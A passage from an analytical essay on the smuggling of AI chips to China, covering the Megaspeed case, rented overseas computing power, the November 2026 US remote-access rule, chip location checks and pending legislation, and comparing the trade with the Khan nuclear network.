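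Prices and delivery times also suggest that seizures were infrequent, since frequent seizures should have pushed prices up and made buyers wait. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 did not cost much more in China than legal ones did in the United States, and that sellers could deliver within weeks. But one Chinese company reportedly ordered 2,400 H100s through a Malaysian broker for $120 million, or $50,000 each, about 40 per cent more than Lui allegedly paid his American supplier. That premium also had to cover the shell company, the rented data-centre space and the broker's profit, so buyers and sellers do not seem to have thought the risk of losing the goods very high.

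## 2023–2026: Megaspeed, rented computing power and the new controls

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without smuggling servers into China by renting the chips in Malaysia or Singapore and using them over the internet. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that was once one of Nvidia's larger customers, faces allegations of both smuggling chips and renting them to Chinese companies.

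Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation of Megaspeed. The company began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. That sum would buy about 57,000 chips at the price Greg Lui allegedly paid for his servers, though newer models cost more. The newspaper alleged that Megaspeed made its chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China.

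Whether Megaspeed broke the law depends partly on who controlled it. Since 2023 the licence requirements have also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to BIS guidance reported by Quartz (2026). If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent that controlled it, it needed a licence even for chips it kept in Singapore. Otherwise it could buy the chips without one but could not send them on to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

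### Seventeen months from "no sell" to the Entity List

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers also carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. These dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

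A "no sell" list binds only the company that keeps it. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia listed it, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered two of Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Many of Nvidia's chips are sold inside servers made by other companies, so a buyer that Nvidia refuses may still get them from another seller.

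Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have closed that route for any seller subject to US rules, but Commerce did not do so until 23 November 2026, when it also added six firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, notes that officials usually refuse licences to sell to listed firms, and that these firms also struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already have.

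Commerce has not explained why it waited 17 months after Nvidia's decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months but that "commerce has the pen". Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since at least June 2025, when agents questioned its chief executive. After that, the usual reason for delaying a public listing, that it can warn a suspect and spoil an investigation, was weaker.

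Other explanations are less flattering. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce agents pursued the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that it then passed to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are looking into whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

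Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local laws, Raj reports in *Explained*. The joint statement of November 2026 announced no charges against the company or Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Officials need only see a risk of diversion to put a company on the Entity List, so a listing is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a conviction.

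Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations in server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and the government barred her from returning to Singapore. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. The same page carries a headline about Indonesian police finding empty server racks at a Megaspeed subsidiary. Someone may have moved the servers, or they may not have arrived yet.

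### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and is not related to Alice Huang, had long denied that smugglers were getting its chips into China. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He reversed himself before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." KIOS's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* and the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* quote the remark.

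He insisted that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted anything. He called the supply chain "complicated and vast" and said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating the company and its affiliates. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas. A person familiar with the matter told KIOS that investigators do not regard Nvidia as a target.

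Jensen Huang's defence is reasonable for a case like Lui's, in which the manufacturers dealt only with a middleman. It is weaker for Megaspeed, which Nvidia knew directly. Alice Huang attended a party with Jensen Huang at a 2024 trade show in Taiwan, after Megaspeed had committed to buying $2 billion of processors. He also testified that he learned of the American investigation that year, so he knew of a warning sign at least five months before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

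His account of that decision shows how hard inspections can be. Servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. Nvidia tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, but "we got the impression they didn’t want us to look at all the boxes", he said, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list.

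It is unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for catching such problems earlier. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Huang also said Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from news reports, and a supplier cannot reliably stop sales to a large customer's affiliates if it does not know who they are.

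His private relationship with Alice Huang, which he says lasted from late 2024 to late 2025 or early 2026, gave him a conflict of interest while Nvidia was deciding whether to keep selling to her company. He did not report the relationship to the board, so it had no chance to remove him from decisions about Megaspeed. He says that his business team managed the account. Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed during the relationship, which suggests that the relationship did not fully protect Megaspeed, though Nvidia might have acted sooner without it.

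Some American officials also suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. Others dispute the evidence, and the attorney general has said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Jensen Huang told senators he did not believe she was a spy. If she was an agent, any leak from Nvidia might have been more serious, but Megaspeed would have needed the same licences either way.

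### Renting chips instead of buying them

A customer can use chips in another country by renting servers from a cloud company. The customer's engineers upload their software and training data from China, run the job on the chips in Malaysia, and download the results. If they have trained a model, the results include its weights, so the most valuable product of the chips reaches China as a file while every server stays at the address on its export papers.

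Remote access can therefore give a Chinese developer much of what smuggled chips would, without the need for false labels or bribed freight forwarders. But the cloud company can cut off the service and may be able to see how much computing power each customer uses, so a developer working on something secret might prefer its own machines.

Chinese companies were already commonly using computing power abroad. In a letter to Lutnick, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Demand from Chinese customers has helped drive the data-centre boom in Southeast Asia, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*.

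Export controls dealt poorly with rented computing power because they apply mainly to the movement of goods and technology. BIS had taken some partial steps. Its January 2026 rule easing H200 sales to China, published in the Federal Register, required the Chinese recipients to screen their own customers for unauthorised remote users. BIS also says that an older control already applied to data-centre capacity if a Chinese company bought it or, as a remote user, accounted for more than half its use. A Chinese company renting a smaller share of a large data centre could still use thousands of chips.

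### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it takes effect before public comment ends. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten. The rule also withdrew the unenforced January 2025 framework, including its control on model weights.

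The new control applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. These countries include Iran, North Korea and Russia, and BIS adds Macau. A company based elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China.

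An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 eight-chip servers. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies a little over 36,000 TPP each. BIS set the limit in computing power, so customers can rent fewer chips as the chips become more powerful.

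The limit covers the total that a company receives from one data centre or from several that share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without reaching the limit. This would be a poor way to train a large model, since the chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly. It would work much better for running finished models, because each user's request can go to a different server.

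The rule also covers indirect customers. If a Singaporean firm rents the chips and trains a model for a company in China, the computing power counts as going to the Chinese company. Exporters must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers and their ultimate owners. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply them, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. A front company could still deceive the data centre about who owns it.

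These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents a large number to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. National Law Review gave the expected effective date as 19 November 2026, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027. American officials can stop the operator of a data centre in Malaysia from buying more chips, though they cannot easily shut the data centre down.

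The rule makes an exception for computing power that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that picks products or videos for each user. Systems that generate text, images or other new content do not qualify. Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception, because it states that operators of recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days. The exception also depends on the customer's honesty, because the same chips can train a language model.

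The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The main exemption is for recipients with an American parent company. Their suppliers must instead send BIS a monthly report that identifies the parties, destination, product and quantity. BIS will judge other applications case by case and consider how well the country enforces its own controls and cooperates with American investigators.

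This exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that businesses renting from an American provider would be less affected by the rule than telecoms companies, research institutes and others that want to own their chips. The exemption makes sense if American ownership makes diversion less likely, but Janford Realtor and Hao Global were also American companies, and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling.

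### Objections from China and the host countries

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning that Washington was applying its law to business between other countries. It also accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

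The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit. A Malaysian company that rents Malaysian servers to a Chinese customer now needs permission from the US government, even if it breaks no Malaysian law. The American answer is that the chips came with conditions, and buyers who dislike them can buy other chips. That answer is weaker for servers bought before the rule existed, because BIS added conditions after the sale.

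Washington's sales policy also complicates the security case. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. But if the chips approved for Tencent were as powerful as H100s, they would provide roughly 200 times the computing power that now triggers a licence requirement for renting abroad. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which makes it harder to defend the policy on the grounds that licensing lets officials choose which Chinese companies get computing power and on what terms.

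The host countries have mostly promised to cooperate. Malaysia said it would comply, and asked Washington for clarification while it investigated alleged re-exports. It plans to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements once it officially receives them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and asked the Americans for a list of buyers.

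His remark is both an admission and an objection. The United States is asking Malaysia to help police goods when American companies know far more than Malaysian customs officers about who ordered them. Sharing the list would take little effort and would let those officers notice when a registered buyer's servers leave the country again.

Malaysia also has a lot of money at stake. Data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the restrictions could at worst cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That estimate assumes that data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. The effect on the whole economy would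 be small, though operators with mainly Chinese customers could lose much of their business.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. He offered to help American officials with checks. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that most of the chips billed to Singapore never enter the country, so those checks would miss them.

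### How to check where a chip is

Before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips. In one method, a computer at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the computer measures the reply time to calculate how far away the chip could be at most.

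Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most this far away:

distance ≤ 100 × *t* kilometres

A reply in 5 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 500 kilometres. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer a computer in Kuala Lumpur over fibre. Smugglers cannot avoid this delay by relaying the message through Malaysia, since the signal still has to reach the chip and return.

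A slow reply proves much less, because network traffic and indirect cable routes add delay. A chip that is where its owner says it is can therefore seem farther away. The company doing the checks would need computers close to its customers' data centres, and a second way to investigate chips that seemed too far away.

The check can also fail because a chip that is switched off, offline or still in its box sends no reply. Huang's testimony suggests that servers can stay in boxes for months. The seller would have to set a deadline for replies and treat a missed deadline as a reason to inspect. A more skilled smuggler could try to extract the secret key from a chip in China and install it in another device in Malaysia, which would then reply in the chip's place. Extracting a key from well-designed hardware should be difficult, but a buyer with thousands of chips would have a strong incentive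 to try.

Location checks would have helped most in a case like Super Micro's. The replicas that prosecutors describe had copied serial-number stickers but no working chips that could sign a message, so inspectors would have known before they travelled which machines to ask about. The same checks would be useless against remote access, because a rented chip is at the location listed in its paperwork.

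Nvidia could also ask operators to run monitoring software that reports which chips are active and how heavily customers are using them. It would be suspicious if a group of servers disappeared from the reports, or if a company bought thousands of chips and barely used them. But the operator controls the building and the network, and may be able to remove the software or block its reports. Usage figures also would not identify the final customer, so investigators would still need the data centre's records, which an operator could falsify.

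### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make some kind of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which would do this, was still a bill on 3 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March, and in November lawmakers were negotiating to include its provisions in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Several chip bills are under discussion at once and are easy to confuse in press accounts. The full House passed a different one, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026.

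Accounts also differ on what the Chip Security Act would require. According to *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026), chipmakers would have to track the location of advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. The committee's version is looser on tracking. It requires a "chip security mechanism", which could be location software or periodic audits at the buyer's premises. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after the law passes to impose the requirement.

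Those provisions come from the bill's text as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. The alleged preparations for the Commerce inspection in the Super Micro case support this objection. Commerce could address it by choosing location checks or ordering unannounced audits, but the version Rehman quotes requires neither.

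Industry groups have opposed the bill. But Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. That removes one argument against the bill, though Nvidia could still object to the cost or to customers' loss of privacy.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 per cent. Another of the measures, the revised AI OVERWATCH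 Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

### Who would do the checking

The federal government spent $122 million enforcing export controls in 2025, according to Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in the CyberScoop article *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*. That is more than twice the $55 million a year that Grunewald and Fist gave for BIS's enforcement, but Burnham's figure may include other agencies. The $122 million has to cover every controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and is about a twentieth of what the buyer in the Super Micro case spent on servers over two years.

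Burnham also describes a shortage of agents, and the November rule adds work in Southeast Asia, where BIS was already short of staff. Officials must decide licence applications for four Southeast Asian countries, read monthly reports on sales to American-owned companies there, and judge whether data centres have checked their customers properly. Location checks could save inspectors some trips by showing which chips have stopped responding, but someone would still have to visit the warehouse.

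Burnham wants Congress to require stricter checks on customers inside the United States, before the goods reach a port. Such a law might have exposed Hao Global, which ordered millions of dollars' worth of chips from a vacant office. It would also move some of the cost of enforcement from BIS to the companies that profit from the sales.

The Justice and Commerce departments cite 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration as evidence that enforcement is working. More agents would probably produce more such cases, but they would not necessarily have sped up the action against Megaspeed, which BIS had identified by 2024 and visited in June 2025. By then the remaining step was to add the company to a list, which Commerce did in November 2026.

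## Which features of the Khan network recur in chip diversion, and which do not

The Commerce Department waited a long time before it blacklisted Megaspeed. Washington was also slow to act against Khan, since it knew a good deal about his network but for years had other priorities. Chip smugglers also use several of the Khan network's methods. But the two trades differ in who sells, who buys and how soon the buyer can use the goods, and these differences make the remedies that worked against Khan less effective against chip diversion.

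Writers on AI policy tend to compare the goods rather than the smugglers. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares chips to fissile material, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens one AI chip processing data to one centrifuge enriching uranium. This section compares the trafficking itself.

| Feature | Khan network | Chip diversion | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
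| Front companies and false end users | Shell companies in Dubai; false end-user certificates | Janford Realtor (alleged), Hao Global; false customers in Southeast Asia | Yes |
| Transit countries with light controls | Dubai as the hub, Malaysia as a workshop | Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Yes, though Malaysia's role has changed |
| Relabelling | Centrifuge parts described as "used machinery" | Invented brand names and unmarked boxes | Yes |
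| Suppliers who profit from not asking | Johan Meyer, and perhaps SCOPE | Some resellers; disputed for manufacturers | Partly |
| Governments that hold back for diplomatic reasons | The US needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan | The US reportedly wants to avoid tension with China | Yes |
| Goods that radiation detectors can find | Mainly the UF6 | None | Nearly the same |
| Direction of the trade | A state's secrets and equipment, sold outward | Finished products, bought inward | No |
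| People who are hard to replace | Khan, Tahir and a few engineers | Few, if any, among the brokers | No |
| Skill the buyer needs | Years of practice | Ordinary data-centre work | No |
| How quickly the goods age | Designs from the 1970s were useful decades later | Newer chips overtake them within a few years | No |
| Legal sales of similar goods to the same country | None known | Some chips licensed for China | No |

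### The methods that recur

Front companies recur because nuclear and chip export controls both depend on what the buyer says about the end user. Khan's shell companies and Alan Hsu's Hao Global both had little more than an empty office. According to The Wire China, Hsu also told the computer maker Lenovo that one of his orders was for an AI company in Thailand. Russia has obtained chips in the same way. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. A pharmaceutical company can claim to need chips for research more easily than a company in a field such as real estate.

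Albright and Hinderstein write that Khan's network was skilled at finding countries that had enough industry to make the parts but weak export laws or little knowledge of nuclear technology. Malaysia fitted that description in 2001. Chip brokers now value Malaysia for its data-centre boom, which makes large server orders believable, much as the oil and gas trade did for orders of aluminium parts for Dubai. Malaysia has since closed the old gap in its law, but its trade minister says the government does not know who imports the chips.

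Grunewald and Fist report that some Chinese sellers relabel their chip shipments as tea or toys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that border officers can detect nuclear material by its radiation but can't detect chips this way. That difference holds for uranium, but Khan's network mostly shipped metal parts, such as the aluminium casings on the BBC China, which would not have set off a radiation detector either.

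According to Albright and Hinderstein, many of Khan's suppliers had little reason, whether from conscience or fear of punishment, to check the stories they were told. American chip companies face stricter laws, but Grunewald and Fist argue that these laws still encourage them to do the minimum. A company commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew of the violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so.

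A front company can know that diversion is banned and still divert chips, so a buyer's awareness of the rule does not show that it will comply. A letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, quotes Jensen Huang as saying that the countries and companies Nvidia sells to "recognize that diversion is not allowed". Large manufacturers do have compliance staff, and Super Micro's put suspicious shipments on hold, which nobody at SCOPE is known to have done. Small resellers are more like Khan's suppliers, because they have less reputation to lose and may earn most of their income from one customer.

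### Holding back for the sake of relations with Beijing

Reuters reported in June 2026 that the United States had held off adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). Unnamed sources said a committee of several departments had approved the additions in 2025, but Commerce had not published them. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for BIS, had reportedly avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions. One source said officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but had not listed those either.

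The gap in new listings is public record. Outlook India reports that Megaspeed, listed in November 2026, was the first addition since October 2025. The motive is less certain, because the account of it comes from anonymous officials and BIS did not explain the gap when Reuters asked. But the firms added in November were all in Southeast Asia, which fits a wish to avoid naming companies in China.

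Any Chinese buyer already needed a licence for H100s, so smuggled ones would have been illegal whether or not DeepSeek was listed. A listing is more useful as a warning about obscure companies, because American suppliers may not know what those companies do.

The United States went easy on Pakistan to keep its help against the Soviet army and later al-Qaeda. With chips, it appears to be going easy on China, where the customers are, because China can retaliate by restricting the rare-earth minerals that American manufacturers need. US prosecutors still bring smuggling cases, however, whereas Pakistan never put Khan on trial. In CyberScoop, Burnham warned the administration not to drop prosecutions in return for trade concessions from Beijing.

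### Where the trades differ

FAS quotes Clary as calling Khan's network "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever". Khan sold designs and equipment that governments had tried to keep secret, whereas a chip broker sells a commercial product, and the buyer learns no more about how to make it than a lawful customer would.

Chip diversion is closer to Khan's earlier work of buying parts for Pakistan than to his later exports, which NTI describes as a reversal of the flow through his channels. Governments never stopped the imports, and their successes in 2003 and 2004 were against the exports.

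Khan's exports depended on a few people with designs, contacts or rare skills, and the network never found a workshop that could make its rotors. A chip broker needs money, a registered company and a freight forwarder, so a customer who loses one broker can find another. The companies that are hard to replace are in the legal chip trade. They include Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most cutting-edge chips, and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC cannot do without. Governments can regulate these companies openly, which they could never do with Khan.

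Libya took three years to get one ready-made P-1 centrifuge running. A Chinese data centre that already has Nvidia servers can probably put a smuggled server to work within days of unpacking it. Officials who miss a shipment of chips therefore have much less time to correct the mistake than officials who missed centrifuge parts.

Chips lose their value sooner than centrifuge designs do. The designs that Khan took in 1975 were still useful to Iran some 30 years later. Buyers still want old chips, as the trade in A100s shows, but a developer that wants to keep up with its rivals has to buy new ones every few years. Each purchase gives investigators another chance to detect the diversion, and even a control that only delays a purchase reduces the chips' value to the buyer.

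Legal sales complicate enforcement against chip smuggling, a problem with no parallel in the Libyan case. The US government has approved H200 sales to China, so an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer strong evidence of smuggling. Burnham adds that American law does not stop Chinese companies from buying restricted chips inside the United States, so prosecutors have to prove an export or a plan to export.

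Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, takes the prosecutions of March 2026 as a sign that licensed sales do not satisfy Chinese demand. The largest of those cases, against the Super Micro defendants, is poor evidence for this because most of the shipments took place before the sales policy changed in December 2025. Licences should reduce demand for smuggled H200s, but not for the newer B200s and B300s, which remain banned.

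### Whether an informer would be enough

Khan's network was small, so one well-placed source could lead investigators to the people who ran it. An informer in a chip warehouse can expose one broker's suppliers and customers, but other brokers may have no connection to them.

Informers should be easier to find, though, because a large server order involves sales staff, auditors, freight companies and warehouse workers. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to reward people who report violations, and to let private citizens sue violators for a share of the penalty. They cite a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Steady tips from many people suit a trade with many brokers better than a single deep infiltration does.

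A hidden tracking device could provide some of the information an informer would, since it can show where a shipment went, though not who paid for it. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that American authorities had put trackers in some server shipments they thought were at risk of diversion to China. Nvidia replied that it does not install secret trackers in its products, but this does not contradict the report, which is about trackers the government installed.

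Investigators also have less to gain from waiting than the British had with Khan. If they let a chip broker keep delivering to trace his associates, buyers would be using the chips in the meantime, and new brokers might have replaced the old ones by the time investigators made arrests.

### Whether one seizure would be enough

Hsu's case shows that a seizure may achieve little. In February 2025 BIS agents in Atlanta detained chips he was trying to export. According to The Wire China, he then switched to a network of Chinese-run warehouses around New York City, where workers allegedly relabelled the goods. Agents later seized $30 million worth of equipment from the relabelling operation. At the price Greg Lui allegedly paid, that equals about 850 chips, or 0.6 per cent of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2024.

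Chips are also easy to divide among shipments. The Republic of Agora (2024) calculates that one small freight box would hold 609 H100s, worth about $24 million at $40,000 each. Huang has made the opposite point, but about a complete system, Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell, which weighs nearly two tons. The large criminal cases mostly involve servers, which are bulkier than loose chips but still ordinary freight.

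The seizure of the BBC China's cargo mattered mainly because it showed the Libyans that their secret nuclear programme had been discovered. Beijing has no comparable secret, because it is well known that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips and that some buy them under licence. Seizing servers can lead to a broker's conviction and raise the cost of the next shipment, but it is unlikely to change Chinese policy.

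### Whether a customer would confess

Libya had little to lose by giving up its programme, whereas Chinese companies would lose chips they already use to earn money or train models. China's government also rejects American licensing rules as coercion, so it has little reason to admit violations. Even if one company confessed fully, other companies' suppliers would stay in business.

Intermediaries are more likely to talk. Willy Sun has already agreed to, and a data-centre company in Malaysia that depends on future American chips has a strong reason to open its records. Washington could gain similar influence over Chinese buyers by making disclosure a condition of licensed sales, but that influence is weak while Nvidia's H200 shipments to China are on hold.

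### "That analogy is stupid"

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Critics of chip controls reject the nuclear comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports the Nvidia chief executive's objection that a billion people have Nvidia processors and that he recommends them to his family, but would not recommend atomic bombs. Huang has a large financial interest in the question, but he is right that a chip is not a weapon and that most of its uses are civilian.

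AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input equivalent to enriched uranium or plutonium. Nuclear controls work as an export cartel because nobody can build a bomb without one of these materials and few countries can supply them. By contrast, smugglers already get AI chips past export controls, rivals can eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. AI also becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, whereas even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position.

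Chips are general-purpose products, and the value of AI increases gradually with computing power. These are good reasons not to treat chips exactly like enriched uranium, but weaker reasons to reject a comparison with Khan's trade, much of which was in dual-use goods. Steel tubes, lathes and inverters are also general-purpose products, and governments control some of them without assuming that each one is a weapon. The gradual value of AI even strengthens the case for imperfect controls. If officials stop half the chips a developer wants, the developer has to train smaller models or wait longer, whereas a country that gets half its centrifuge parts may still build a bomb.

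But controls on AI chips are more burdensome because the chips have so many uses. Thousands of honest companies want AI servers and have to go through the checks, whereas few ever needed 10,000 centrifuge casings.

The nuclear precedent can also be used to argue against the controls. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby suggests that Washington had to choose between denying chips to China and recruiting it to help keep AI from terrorists and rogue states. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, replies that China would not have cooperated in good faith. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union quietly cooperated on locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons while remaining enemies. The choice may therefore be less stark than Mallaby thinks, though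 the precedent does not show that Beijing would accept a similar arrangement on AI.

### Whether controls speed up China's own chip industry

A company that cannot buy foreign chips has a strong reason to buy domestic ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports restricting the spread of chips but acknowledges that this encourages smuggling, domestic supply chains and algorithms that need less computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expects that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and not just because of smuggling.

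Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* says that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, relies entirely on Chinese chips and can write code about as well as recent American systems. The article argues that if extra computing power no longer makes models much better, there is less reason to deny it to China.

McGuire answers that China can make good models but too few chips. He estimates that Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions. Based on Huawei's plans, he expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about five times as good as Huawei's to 17 times as good in two years. He also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba complain of a shortage of computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the Brookings premise. However, McGuire is defending a policy he helped to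 make. GLM-5 shows that a small share of the world's chips can be enough for one capable model, though not that China could train and run many of them at the scale American companies do.

Selling more chips might not slow Huawei much either. Burnham notes that China was pushing its companies towards domestic components anyway. Advocates of exports hope that Chinese developers will depend on American technology, as countries that bought Huawei's 5G equipment came to depend on Huawei. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* replies that 5G equipment ties the buyer to the maker's software, while AI chips are general-purpose hardware. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, does make switching harder, so exports would probably create some dependence. But Beijing could order companies to switch once Huawei's chips were good enough.

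The controls have therefore probably increased Chinese investment in chips, as critics claim, and limited the computing power available to China in the meantime, as supporters claim. Iran and North Korea likewise learned to make their own centrifuges, but only after many years.

### Whether smuggled chips are a "dead end"

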